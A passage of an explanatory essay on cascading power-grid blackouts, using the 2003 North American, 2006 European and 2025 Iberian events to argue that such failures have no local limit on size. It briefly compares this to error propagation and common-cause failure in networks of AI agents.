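# Cascading blackouts in interconnected power grids as failures with no local limit on size

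## How an interconnected grid works, and what it means for a failure to have no local limit

A cascading blackout is a loss of electricity in which each failure on a power grid raises the chance of the next, so that people lose power far from where the trouble began. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that a cascade starting in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Cascades matter to the study of accidents in general because no quantity at the starting point limits the harm, whereas the harm from a fire or an explosion usually depends on how much fuel or explosive was at the site. The same reasoning might extend to networks of AI systems, where an error in one system can pass to others, but whether it does depends on details of how grids work.

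### Supply and demand from second to second

A power grid is the network of high-voltage lines and substations that joins power plants to consumers. Nearly all of it runs on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The frequency, or number of full cycles per second, is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. In 2004 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained that nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Batteries have become far more common since then, and they help, but they too must deliver the right amount of power at the right second.

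What happens when the match fails? Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through a case. Thirty generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW) each supply a demand of 30,000 MW, roughly the average for Florida. One generator fails. The customers' appliances go on drawing 30,000 MW, and the missing 1,000 MW comes out of the motion of the 29 machines that are still turning. Each of them holds about 4 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy, or four billion joules, and each now gives up an extra 34 MW from that store. So they slow down. Rotational energy goes with the square of speed, which means that the frequency after t seconds is

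f(t) = 60 × √(1 − P·t / E)

where P is the lost power and E the energy in the remaining machines. With P at 1 gigawatt (GW) and E at 115 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency is 59.7 Hz after one second and passes 59.5 Hz just before the end of the next. At 59.5 Hz automatic equipment in most of the United States starts to disconnect customers. The whole drop is less than one per cent, and no human operator could react in time to stop it.

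Governors are devices on the generators that sense the falling speed and open valves to let in more steam or water. A typical plant can raise its output by only 0.3% to 2% of its capacity per second. In the example, the extra power begins to arrive after about half a second and stops the fall in frequency after about three seconds, at a little above 59.6 Hz. Many motors also help by drawing less power as they slow. No customers lose supply, and operators and their control systems bring the frequency back to 60 Hz over the following minutes.

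Frequency therefore shows whether the grid as a whole has enough power. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, is more local and can sag in one city while staying normal in the next. It depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth to build the magnetic and electric fields in motors, transformers and lines. When lines are heavily loaded, generators can deliver reactive power only over short distances, so each region needs its own sources. If a region has too little, its voltage can collapse, and equipment disconnects as the voltage falls. Too much reactive power can raise the voltage above what the insulation can withstand.

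### One machine with many paths

A synchronous interconnection is a set of alternating-current grids whose generators all turn in step at a shared frequency. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards, compares each interconnection to "a single large machine" in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The four main interconnections in North America are the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. Only direct-current links join them. These controlled connections carry power between two grids without making them share a frequency, so a slowdown on one side does not slow the generators on the other.

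Utilities built these large machines for good reasons. A utility on its own has to keep enough spare capacity on standby to replace its largest plant. If it connects to its neighbours, they can share the spare capacity, and the loss of any one plant disturbs the frequency less because more spinning mass resists the change. The largest plant does not grow in step with the grid, either. The figures that Denholm and colleagues give for the three main US grids make the advantage plain:

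| Interconnection | Average demand in 2018 (GW) | Largest sudden loss in operators' plans (MW) | That loss as a share of average demand | Automatic disconnection of customers starts at (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 354 | 4,500 | 1.3% | 59.5 |
| Western | 100 | 2,626 | 2.6% | 59.5 |
| Texas | 43 | 2,750 | 6.4% | 59.3 |

The Texas grid has to withstand about the same loss of generation as the Western Interconnection with less than half the inertia. A larger grid is safer against ordinary power plant failures, which happen somewhere nearly every day.

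A drawback of connecting grids is that nobody has much control over where the power goes. Alternating current divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the current. Devices that steer the flow exist, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged them too expensive for general use. Suppose a plant in area A sells 300 MW to a city in area B, and three identical lines join A, B and a third area, C, in a triangle. The route through C has twice the impedance of the direct line, so it carries 100 MW and the direct line carries 200, although C has no part in the sale. A contract fixes only the net amount that each area should import or export, and operators adjust their generators to keep the metered total near it. If the direct line fails, the route through C immediately carries all 300 MW, three times its earlier share, and its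 lines may overload if they were already heavily loaded with C's own power.

### What the protective equipment does

A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags. If it comes too close to a tree, the current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. To prevent lasting damage, engineers fit lines and generators with protective relays, which disconnect them when measurements indicate a danger to the equipment. Each relay protects its own piece of equipment and relies mostly on local readings. This protection is sensible because a burnt-out transformer can take many months to replace. But when a relay disconnects a line, the power that line was carrying shifts to the other lines, and can overload one of them.

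Operators therefore run the grid so that at every moment it can lose any single element, even its most important generator or line, and keep everything else within safe limits. They call this the N-1 criterion. After a loss, the American rules in force in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to get the grid ready to withstand another. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets the same criterion in European law and obliges the grid operators of continental Europe to hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of at least 3,000 MW. After a large enough drop in frequency, half of that reserve must arrive within 15 seconds and all of it within 30.

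The N-1 criterion offers little assurance if a second element fails before operators have finished adjusting to the first failure, or if lightning knocks out two lines that share the same towers. Operators run a few areas, such as some large cities, to withstand two losses at once. Doing that everywhere would leave much more capacity idle.

When the reserves fall short, load shedding deliberately cuts off some customers to rebalance supply and demand, which may prevent a larger blackout. Much of it is automatic and follows steps chosen in advance, with more customers disconnected the further the frequency falls. A draft of the European Commission's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) set the first compulsory step for continental Europe at 49 Hz, with 5% of the total load disconnected.

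In a severe disturbance, enough lines may open to split the grid into electrical islands, which are separated parts that must each balance their own supply and demand. An island that was importing power before the split suddenly has too little, and one that was exporting has too much. Some islands shed enough load to settle at their own frequency and keep supplying most of their customers, while others black out within seconds. Separation can stop a cascade at the new boundary, but it can also black out an area that can't balance supply and demand by itself.

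### Two kinds of accident

A magazine that holds ten tonnes of TNT can release at most about 42 billion joules if it explodes. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the charge, so doubling that distance would take eight times as much explosive. An inspector who knows how much TNT is stored can draw a circle on a map beforehand and keep houses outside it.

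Suppose a power line sags into a tree. The short circuit burns some branches, and a relay opens the line in a fraction of a second. Very little energy does any damage at the spot, but several hundred megawatts move to other lines. What happens next depends on how heavily loaded those lines were, how engineers set relays in the neighboring state, and whether anyone in the control room noticed. Inspecting the line and the tree therefore can't show how far the failure will spread.

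We can distinguish the two cases using three terms. The local inventory is the amount of hazardous material or energy at the site where an accident starts, which limits the harm it can do. The footprint is everything a failure reaches, measured here as the number of people or megawatts of demand cut off. The ceiling is the largest footprint physically possible.

The inventory stored at the magazine limits how large an accident there can be. Sites on a grid also store energy, but the limit on a grid failure is the size of the whole interconnection. A large spinning generator holds 4 gigawatt-seconds, roughly the energy of a tonne of TNT. That is enough energy to wreck the building around it, but it can't be used to estimate how many cities might lose power if the generator trips. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout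 risk*, point out that whatever curve best fits the sizes of past blackouts has to end at the loss of an entire interconnection.

A cascade's footprint can be much smaller than its ceiling. The 2003 cascade cut off 61,800 MW of demand, about 10% of the load of the Eastern Interconnection, and left the Western and Texas grids untouched. India's blackouts of July 2012 cut off a much larger share of the grids they struck. The footprint does not measure deaths or how long the power was out. In 2003, parts of the United States waited four days for power, while others had it back much sooner.

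An "unbounded" failure is one whose size is not limited at the point where it starts. A blackout still cannot cut off more customers than the interconnection serves, and most grid faults cut off none.

### The claim in four premises

The argument that blackouts are a model for failures without a local limit, and that networks of AI systems can fail in the same way, rests on four premises:

1. Nothing at the site of the first fault limits the damage.
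2. The hard ceiling is the interconnection.
3. Larger interconnections therefore carry a risk of larger failures.
4. Networks of AI systems are alike in these respects.

Premise 1 is only that a small first fault does not guarantee a small affected area. The size of the first fault still matters. In the 30,000 MW example, a sudden loss of 2,000 MW leaves about one second before load shedding starts, while a loss of 500 MW leaves more than six, so a bigger first loss is more likely to lead to something worse. One aim of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the final form of the emergency code, is to stop an incident from propagating into a widespread disturbance.

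Premise 2 depends on what can cross the boundary between grids. If the grid at one end of a direct-current link collapses, the grid at the other end loses whatever power the link was delivering. That can be a serious disturbance, but the link's capacity limits it and operators can plan for it. The boundary would no longer limit the failure if something other than alternating current carried it across. Faulty control software installed on both sides of the link could do this. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier, without one failure causing another.

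The "therefore" in premise 3 is weak because a higher ceiling makes a larger failure possible but does not make one likely. The table above gives a reason to expect larger failures to be less likely in a larger grid, since the largest planned loss is a much smaller fraction of the Eastern Interconnection than of Texas. But a larger grid also has more places where a cascade can start and more neighbours for it to reach. The historical record does not show how likely a failure near the ceiling is, because neither the Eastern nor the Western Interconnection, the two largest North American grids, has ever blacked out entirely or almost entirely. Carreras and colleagues find it unclear whether such events are merely too rare to have happened yet or extremely unlikely.

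Premise 4 concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software and may exchange messages with other agents. The comparison with a grid holds only if an error in one agent raises the chance of an error in the next, as a failed line does, and if the network of agents has an outer edge, as an interconnection does. Common-cause failure would also have to be ruled out, since many agents run on copies of the same model and could all go wrong at once for that reason alone. Cutting the connections between agents would not prevent such a failure. A wrong message also differs from the load of a failed line, because an agent may check the message and discard it, while neighbouring lines take on the load whether or not they can carry it. Experiments can measure how often agents discard wrong messages.

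## How a local fault spread in North America in 2003, and why it stopped

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio, where a utility called FirstEnergy ran the grid. Trouble built up there for about two hours, then spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes. The blackout cut off supply to 61,800 MW of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counted more than 508 generating units shut down at 265 power plants.

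### An ordinary afternoon in Ohio

The day was warm but not extreme, at 31°C. Demand from FirstEnergy's customers peaked at 12,165 MW, well below the record of 13,299 MW. The Cleveland-Akron area had few power plants for its size, and two large units there were already out of service. At 13:31 a third, Eastlake 5, shut down. Its controls had strengthened the generator's magnetic field to hold up a sagging voltage, and a protective device disconnected the generator before its windings could overheat. By 15:00 FirstEnergy was importing about a fifth of its power.

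At 15:05 the grid was still within the rules. Investigators later built a computer model of its state at that time, matched the model to recordings from more than 1,500 places, and simulated more than 800 single failures. The modelled grid withstood every one.

By then the operators could no longer see what was happening. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had stalled while processing an alarm. No further alarms sounded, printed or appeared on the screens, and the system could not report that its alarms had stopped. The server running the software failed at 14:41. Its work, including the stalled program, passed automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they never asked the operators whether the alarms worked. NERC, which ran its own investigation, notes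 that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in the hour and a half before the operators suspected a problem.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring reliability across the region, including FirstEnergy's area. It relied on a state estimator, software that calculates the voltages and flows across a grid from a limited set of measurements. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a bad result. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute cycle to find the error and fixed it, but forgot to switch the cycle back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but by then a line in southern Ohio had failed. The model still listed the line as working, so the estimator could not reach a solution. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04.

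At 14:32 the neighbouring utility American Electric Power (AEP) telephoned FirstEnergy to ask about a line that had briefly opened and closed again. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not follow up. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called them repeatedly about voltage swings and said at 15:46, "It's not looking good," by which time FirstEnergy had lost three of its main lines.

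### Three lines and three trees

A line or generator trips when protective equipment disconnects it automatically. The Task Force reconstructed how heavily each important line was loaded when it tripped. The 345-kilovolt (kV) lines carried power in bulk, and the underlying 138-kV network was weaker.

| Time | Line | Voltage (kV) | Load as a share of the line's rating | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
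| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 345 | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 345 | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 345 | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:55 | Dale-West Canton | 138 | 160–180% | Sagged into a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | 345 | above 120% | Relay operated without a short circuit |

The first three lines failed because trees had grown too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Where the Harding-Chamberlin line failed, the wire hung about 14 metres above the ground, and the remains of the felled tree measured nearly 13 metres. A crew trimming trees nearby saw the Hanna-Juniper line touch a tree. FirstEnergy cleared its routes every five years, which was common in the industry at the time.

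At the start, the failures were only partly a cascade. NERC calls the three tree contacts common-mode failures because unchecked tree growth lay behind all of them, and considers it extremely unlikely that three such lines would have failed at random so close together in calm weather. Each line might have touched a tree that summer even if the others had not failed. But each loss also put more current through the remaining lines, heating them and making them sag further. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that counts real and reactive power together) shifted to other routes, and the load on Star-South Canton jumped from 82% to 120% of its normal rating. That line was still within its emergency rating when it hit a tree ten minutes later.

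After that, overloads caused most of the failures. Power bound for Cleveland and Akron shifted to the lower-voltage 138-kV network, where sixteen lines eventually failed and about 600 MW of customers lost supply. The Dale-West Canton line ran far above its rating for about twenty minutes. When it failed, its load shifted back to the higher-voltage Sammis-Star line, the last strong route into northern Ohio from the southeast, which tripped two seconds later without having touched anything.

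### Why relays tripped lines that had no fault

The usual relay on a long transmission line divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so the impedance Z (voltage divided by current) falls. Since every kilometre of wire adds impedance, Z shows roughly how far away the short circuit is. Engineers use this to give each relay three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line, and the relay trips the line at once for a fault there. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and has a delay of one or two seconds. It is a backup in case the equipment on another line fails to clear a fault there.

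Suppose an imaginary 345-kV line has an impedance of 30 ohms (Ω) from end to end, and engineers have set its zones at 24, 36 and 90 Ω. The normal voltage between each wire and the ground is about 200 kV. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Voltage (kV) | Current (amperes) | Z (Ω) | What the relay does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | Nothing |
| Short circuit halfway along the line | 100 | 6,700 | 15 | Trips at once (zone 1) |
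| Short circuit on a distant line | 170 | 2,000 | 85 | Starts the zone 3 timer |
| Overload at low voltage, no short circuit | 180 | 2,100 | 86 | Starts the zone 3 timer |

The relay measures nearly the same Z in the last two rows, but the outcomes usually differ. When a distant line has a short circuit, its own relays normally clear it in a fraction of a second, Z rises again and the timer resets. Nothing clears an overload, so the timer runs out and the relay trips a healthy line.

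Low voltage does more harm here than one might expect. Three wires carrying total power S at voltage V each need a current of S / 3V, and so

Z = 3V² / S

The overloaded line in the example carries 1,134 MVA. If the voltage had stayed at 200 kV, the impedance at the same power would have been 106 Ω, which is outside zone 3, and the line would have stayed in service. The 10% fall in voltage reduced the impedance by 19%. The Task Force found that some lines in the path of a power surge on August 14 stayed in service because their voltage held up.

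Just before the 500-kV Branchburg-Ramapo line between New Jersey and New York tripped, it was carrying 4,500 amperes at 79% of its normal voltage, which gives an apparent impedance of about 51 Ω. At full voltage, the same power would have given 81 Ω.

Real relays also use the timing between the voltage and current waves, which the example leaves out. This timing normally helps them distinguish load from short circuits, but heavy reactive flow shifts it towards what a short circuit produces. On the Sammis-Star line, reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day, and the voltage at the Star substation had dropped to about 91% of normal. The line's zone 3 relay operated as designed.

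Over the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way, some of them on zone 2 relays in Michigan that engineers had set to reach far past the end of the line with no deliberate delay. All of these relays operated as set, but the investigators called them the common mode of failure that sped up the geographic spread. An overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag, so the relays were protecting the lines from a danger that was minutes away, while the trips endangered the rest of the grid within seconds. Without the trips, each line might have held for as long as 20 to 30 minutes, depending on wind and clearance, and operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to notice and cut demand. No model could determine the length of that delay precisely, so this part of the finding is a judgement.

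### Seven minutes

For three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the grid stabilized after each new loss. Then two more 345-kV lines in Ohio tripped, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW, because Cleveland and Toledo still needed power and the direct routes from the south and west were out of service.

The routes across Michigan failed between 16:10:36 and 16:10:38. At 16:10:38.6 the last 345-kV line running east from Cleveland along the southern shore of Lake Erie also tripped. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw outside power only through Ontario, so power flowed around the lake from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. The flow across the Ontario-Michigan border rose from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700 MW within about a second. Cleveland and Toledo then separated from Detroit, which removed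 a large block of demand from the Michigan side, and by 16:10:40 the border flow had reversed to 2,100 MW into Ontario.

From this point, power swings drove the cascade instead of successive line overloads. Generators in different places sped up and slowed down relative to each other, and some around Detroit fell out of step with the rest of the interconnection. The swings lowered voltages and raised currents along their path, and relays tripped lines in response. By 16:10:45 the Northeast, including most of Ontario and eastern Michigan, had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. Within a few more seconds, New England had separated from New York, and New York had split into an eastern and a western island.

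The power plants mostly went last:

| Period | Generators tripped |
|---|---|
| From the Sammis-Star trip until Cleveland separated from Pennsylvania (16:05:57 to 16:10:38.6) | 29 |
| Until the Northeast separated (16:10:45) | 50 |
| After the islands had formed | 431 |

More than four-fifths of them tripped after the Northeast had split into islands. The islands that went dark had mostly been importing power, and automatic load shedding could not reduce demand enough to match supply. Eastern New York shed 7,115 MW, but its frequency kept falling. Ontario shed 7,800 MW in two steps, but its frequency still fell to 56 Hz, and at 16:11:58 a general shutdown cut off 22,500 MW of demand there, including in Toronto and Ottawa. Western New York briefly had too much generation because it had disconnected its own customers while keeping two large Ontario hydroelectric stations. Its frequency rose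 to 63.4 Hz, which tripped five nuclear units.

Some generators tripped earlier than necessary. The Task Force found units with relays set to trip them when voltage fell to 90% of normal, or at even higher voltages, although it saw no reason for a setting above 80%. Many other units had settings that were not coordinated with their region's load shedding, so they disconnected before load shedding had restored the balance between generation and demand. It is hard to know how much these settings contributed, because the owners of 40% of the units that shut down gave no useful explanation for the shutdowns.

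### Why the cascade stopped

The cascade was over by 16:13, and the south and west of the Eastern Interconnection were almost unaffected. Nobody had planned for it to stop there, and no operator caused the grid to split.

The cascade stopped partly because a disturbance weakens as it travels along the lines, and far enough from Ohio the swings in voltage and current were too small to trip anything. AEP's 765-kV lines to the south, and the dense 500-kV network of PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states, could also absorb swings that would have tripped weaker lines. The cascade went north through Michigan, where there were fewer lines and each had to carry a larger share of the surge.

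The relays determined most of the blackout's boundary. Two 345-kV lines, 285 and 333 kilometres long, ran from Homer City in Pennsylvania into New York. Lines that long have a high impedance, so even zone 1, which has no delay, covers a wide range of readings, and both lines tripped almost as soon as the surge reached them. The same kind of relay that had spread the failure out of Ohio thus separated Pennsylvania from it. Once the remaining alternating-current ties had opened, no more power could flow from the rest of the interconnection into the Northeast. This left the southern side with about 3,700 MW of surplus generation that had been supplying the Northeast. The grid there could handle the surplus, and its frequency stood at 60.3 Hz.

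Only direct-current links connected Québec to its neighbours, and the blackout had little effect there. The links kept delivering power to western New York and New England throughout. New England had been sending almost 600 MW to New York when the two separated, so it had spare generation, and most of the region kept power together with Canada's Maritime Provinces. Another island, mostly in western New York, kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand, and operators used it as the base for restoring New York and Ontario.

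This account is more certain for the first minutes than for the last. When the Task Force published its findings, its simulation of the cascade had reached only 16:10:40, five seconds before the Northeast separated. The Task Force based its best hypotheses about later events on the recordings, and warned that explanations of such fast and complex events might never be fully provable.

### What could have prevented it

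Cutting off some customers early would probably have saved the rest. The investigators concluded that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. They calculated that this would have reduced the load on the Sammis-Star line from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9%. The 1,500 MW was more than a fifth of demand in the Cleveland-Akron area and about 2% of what the whole region went on to lose.

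According to the same modelling, a smaller cut of 500 MW would have prevented the later Sammis-Star trip if made before the Star-South Canton line was lost at 15:41, though it couldn't have kept that line from touching a tree. The Task Force is not entirely consistent about the deadline, since it also writes that by 15:46 it may have been too late for even a large cut to help. After 16:05:57 no cut could have helped. In any case, FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell. It could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its written plan for rotating cuts involved sending people out to work the switches.

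At 15:35 AEP tried a milder measure, asking PJM to cancel 350 MW of power sales across the region to relieve the Star-South Canton line. The line tripped while they were still discussing the request. Canceling the sales would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers and very little belonged to sales that anyone could cancel.

Another idea is to install equipment at the borders between regions that detects an approaching cascade and deliberately cuts the connection. The investigators simulated such schemes and concluded that they would have been ineffective that day. Nothing happened early enough to trigger them, and separating the regions could itself have set off swings as damaging as the ones it was meant to keep out. The investigators found no way for one region to have protected itself alone, so prevention was up to FirstEnergy and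 those overseeing it.

In 2003 nobody could compel a utility to meet the industry's reliability standards. NERC relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*), and it had no standard for keeping trees away from lines. A NERC panel had recommended mandatory rules in 1997, but none of the several bills in Congress that contained NERC's proposed text became law. The blackout supplied the political momentum, and Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005 with NERC's wording almost unchanged. In 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put NERC in charge of writing and enforcing the standards, under the commission's oversight. The first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, according to the law firm Troutman's *the brief history of mandatory reliability standards*, and ElectricNet (2007) reported that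 violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

### Did the tree or the region set the size?

The argument's first premise was that nothing at the site of the first fault limits the damage. The failure of the Harding-Chamberlin line, which was carrying less than half its rated capacity when it touched a tree, fits this premise about as well as any case could.

At 14:02 that afternoon, the 345-kV Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio also hit a tree and tripped. Its loss stopped MISO's state estimator from working but had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The two faults were similar and happened an hour apart, but they had very different consequences because of the surrounding grid.

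This also supports the objection that a local inventory may still limit the damage, in the form of stress already present in the region. There is good evidence that Cleveland and Akron were under stress. The grid there passed the test of 800 single failures, but the Task Force still called it highly vulnerable. If the Perry nuclear plant had tripped before 15:05, another 150 MW of demand, or about 2%, could have caused a voltage collapse. FirstEnergy had not done the studies that would have revealed this. The tree contact was also not enough by itself to cause the blackout. NERC lists the failed alarms, the poor trimming and the weak support from the regional coordinators as causes, and holds that removing any one of them could have prevented the blackout.

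The objection explains how the cascade began much better than it explains how far it spread. A tree contact is a minor event in a well-run grid with spare capacity, so it is misleading to quote the premise as if any fault could black out half a continent. But demand in the Cleveland-Akron area was 6,715 MW, and the blackout cut off nine times that much. In New York, Ontario and New England, flows were typical for summer and equipment was in a secure state until the first big power swing. Whether a city there kept its power depended on things like how much its island had been importing and how engineers had set the relays on lines hundreds of kilometres from Ohio.

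Operators could have seen the danger before the second line, Hanna-Juniper, failed. NERC found that if MISO's monitoring tool had received current data on which lines were out, it would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line. Hanna-Juniper failed 22 minutes later, 26 minutes after the first line. The rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid safe again, so meeting that deadline might not have been enough.

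## How grids split and shed load in Europe in 2006 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025

When a cascade moves too fast for operators to respond, a grid has two automatic defences left, which are separating into electrical islands and shedding load. In 2003 they failed to prevent a blackout in Ontario. In 2006 they kept continental Europe's grid running after it had split into three parts. They operated again in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but the whole mainland of both countries lost power.

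### A ship on the river Ems

The disturbance of 4 November 2006 began with a planned line shutdown for a cruise ship, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. UCTE was the association of grid operators for continental Europe, whose shared grid supplied about 450 million people. In September, a shipyard asked E.ON Netz, one of the German operators, to switch off a 380-kV line across the river Ems so that the *Norwegian Pearl* could pass on its way to the North Sea. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It scheduled the shutdown for 01:00 on 5 November, calculated that its grid would still meet the N-1 criterion, and told its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both calculated that their own grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz and TenneT also agreed to reduce cross-border capacity for power sales by 350 MW that night.

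On 3 November the shipyard asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier, at 22:00 on the 4th. E.ON Netz agreed based on a rough estimate. It left the change out of the forecast it sent to other operators on the evening of the 3rd, and told RWE and TenneT only at 19:00 on the 4th. By then the capacity auction rules no longer allowed a cut in cross-border sales, so the precaution agreed for the original time did not cover the new one.

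Just before the switching, E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without running the calculation, that the grid would still withstand any single failure. RWE ran a calculation, but it left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid. At 21:38 and 21:39 E.ON Netz opened the line's two circuits, and more than 600 MW moved onto the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connected the two companies' grids. Investigators later calculated that losing either of two other lines would then have tripped the connecting line immediately. The relay at E.ON Netz's end was set to trip the line at 3,000 amperes and the relay at RWE's end at 2,100. E.ON Netz's dispatchers had not used the lower figure in their planning, although RWE maintains that it had supplied it years earlier.

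RWE telephoned several times to warn that the margin was thin. Shortly after 22:00 the flow gradually rose as power plant output and cross-border sales changed on the hour, and at 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action. Changing the output of power plants would have taken at least 15 minutes, and German procedures required dispatchers to try measures that cost nothing first. At 22:10:11 E.ON Netz therefore joined two sets of conductors in the Landesbergen substation, again without a calculation, expecting the current on the line to fall by about 80 amperes. The current instead rose by 67 amperes, and two seconds later the relay at RWE's end tripped the line.

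### Three islands in fifteen seconds

Overloaded lines then tripped one after another from northern Germany to Austria, Hungary and Croatia. As voltages collapsed, relays that measure impedance opened the last of them, much as in Ohio. By 22:10:28 the continental grid had become three islands:

| Island | Generation before the split (MW) | Balance after the split (MW) | Most extreme frequency (Hz) | Demand shed (MW) | Minutes until reconnection |
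|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (from Portugal to western Germany, Italy and Slovenia) | 182,700 | 8,940 short | about 49.0 | about 17,000 of customers and 1,600 of pumps | 37 |
| North-East (including eastern Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic) | 62,300 | more than 10,000 surplus | about 51.4 | none | 37 |
| South-East (the Balkans and Greece) | 29,100 | about 770 short | about 49.7 | none | 39 |

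The western island had been importing power from the east, and its frequency fell by 1 Hz in eight seconds. At 49.5 Hz, pumped-storage plants stopped pumping water uphill. The frequency kept falling, and relays began to disconnect customers near 49 Hz. The frequency stopped falling 11 seconds after the split.

More than 15 million households lost power, most of them because load shedding cut them off to keep the rest of the island running. The cuts were spread over many countries and ranged from 3% of demand in the Netherlands to 19% in Portugal. National plans differed, as did the accuracy of the frequency meters, some of which could be wrong by as much as 0.15 Hz. The frequency only just reached 49 Hz, so some relays never operated.

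The split left the western island about 9,000 MW short, but nearly 19,000 MW of load had to be cut because generators with a combined output of 10,900 MW then tripped there. Nearly all of them were small. Large power plants had to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, but connection rules allowed wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants on the local networks to disconnect at 49.5 Hz. About 60% of the wind generation and 30% of the heat-and-power plants did so. The only large unit to trip was a plant of about 700 MW in Spain. In 2003, by contrast, hundreds of generating units tripped after the islands formed, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

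Operators in the west started another 16,800 MW of generation to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz, using nearly all of their 18,500 MW of declared reserves. They restored the frequency by about 22:25, though some local network companies slowed the recovery by reconnecting customers too early.

### Wind turbines that came back by themselves

The north-eastern island had a power surplus of 10,000 MW. At first, the tripping of wind turbines helped by removing 6,200 MW of this surplus, which brought the frequency down to about 50.3 Hz. But the turbines were set to reconnect automatically once frequency and voltage came back into range. Grid operators could not control them and in many cases could not see their output.

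From 22:13 the frequency rose again. Many of the coal plants in eastern Germany were already running near their minimum, so operators in Poland and the Czech Republic had to cut most of the surplus by turning down their own plants. This controlled the frequency but caused more and more wind power to flow from northern Germany across their grids. By 22:35 a Czech line was carrying up to 140% of its limit. UCTE judged that the island was in real danger of splitting again.

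Rejoining the islands relieved the overload. Operators can close a line between two grids only when their frequencies nearly match, because otherwise the two sides swing against each other and the line trips. E.ON Netz made several attempts with a difference of about 0.3 Hz, and the longest connection lasted four seconds. At 22:47:23 a shorter line stayed connected with a difference of 0.18 Hz, and operators closed others within minutes. The south-eastern island, which had needed no load shedding, rejoined two minutes later, and supply was normal everywhere in less than two hours.

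Nobody directed this centrally. Most operators did not learn until the next day that the grid had split into three. UCTE called the result a remarkable achievement and thought that waiting to coordinate might have given the north-eastern island time to split further. It also found that operators had activated reserves across the west without checking how this would affect the lines, though fortunately no critical overload followed.

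The direct-current links to England and Scandinavia kept carrying about 4,200 MW in total, and the grids at their far ends were undisturbed. Morocco's alternating-current link to Spain tripped at 49.5 Hz, and Morocco had to shed 300 to 350 MW of demand.

### Why the voltage rose in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association that replaced UCTE, had appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate.

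High-voltage lines both produce and absorb reactive power. To a good approximation, the net amount that a line produces is

Q = B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a line produces 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) from the first term and absorbs 100 from the second, so that the two cancel. If the current halves, the second term falls to 25 and the line becomes a net source of 75 MVAr. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage, and something has to absorb the excess.

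In Spain three kinds of equipment absorbed most of the reactive power. Conventional power plants have regulators that make them absorb more when the voltage rises. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb it whenever they are connected, but operators had to switch them by hand. Wind and solar plants absorbed it at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules required, meaning in constant proportion to the real power they produced, whatever the voltage.

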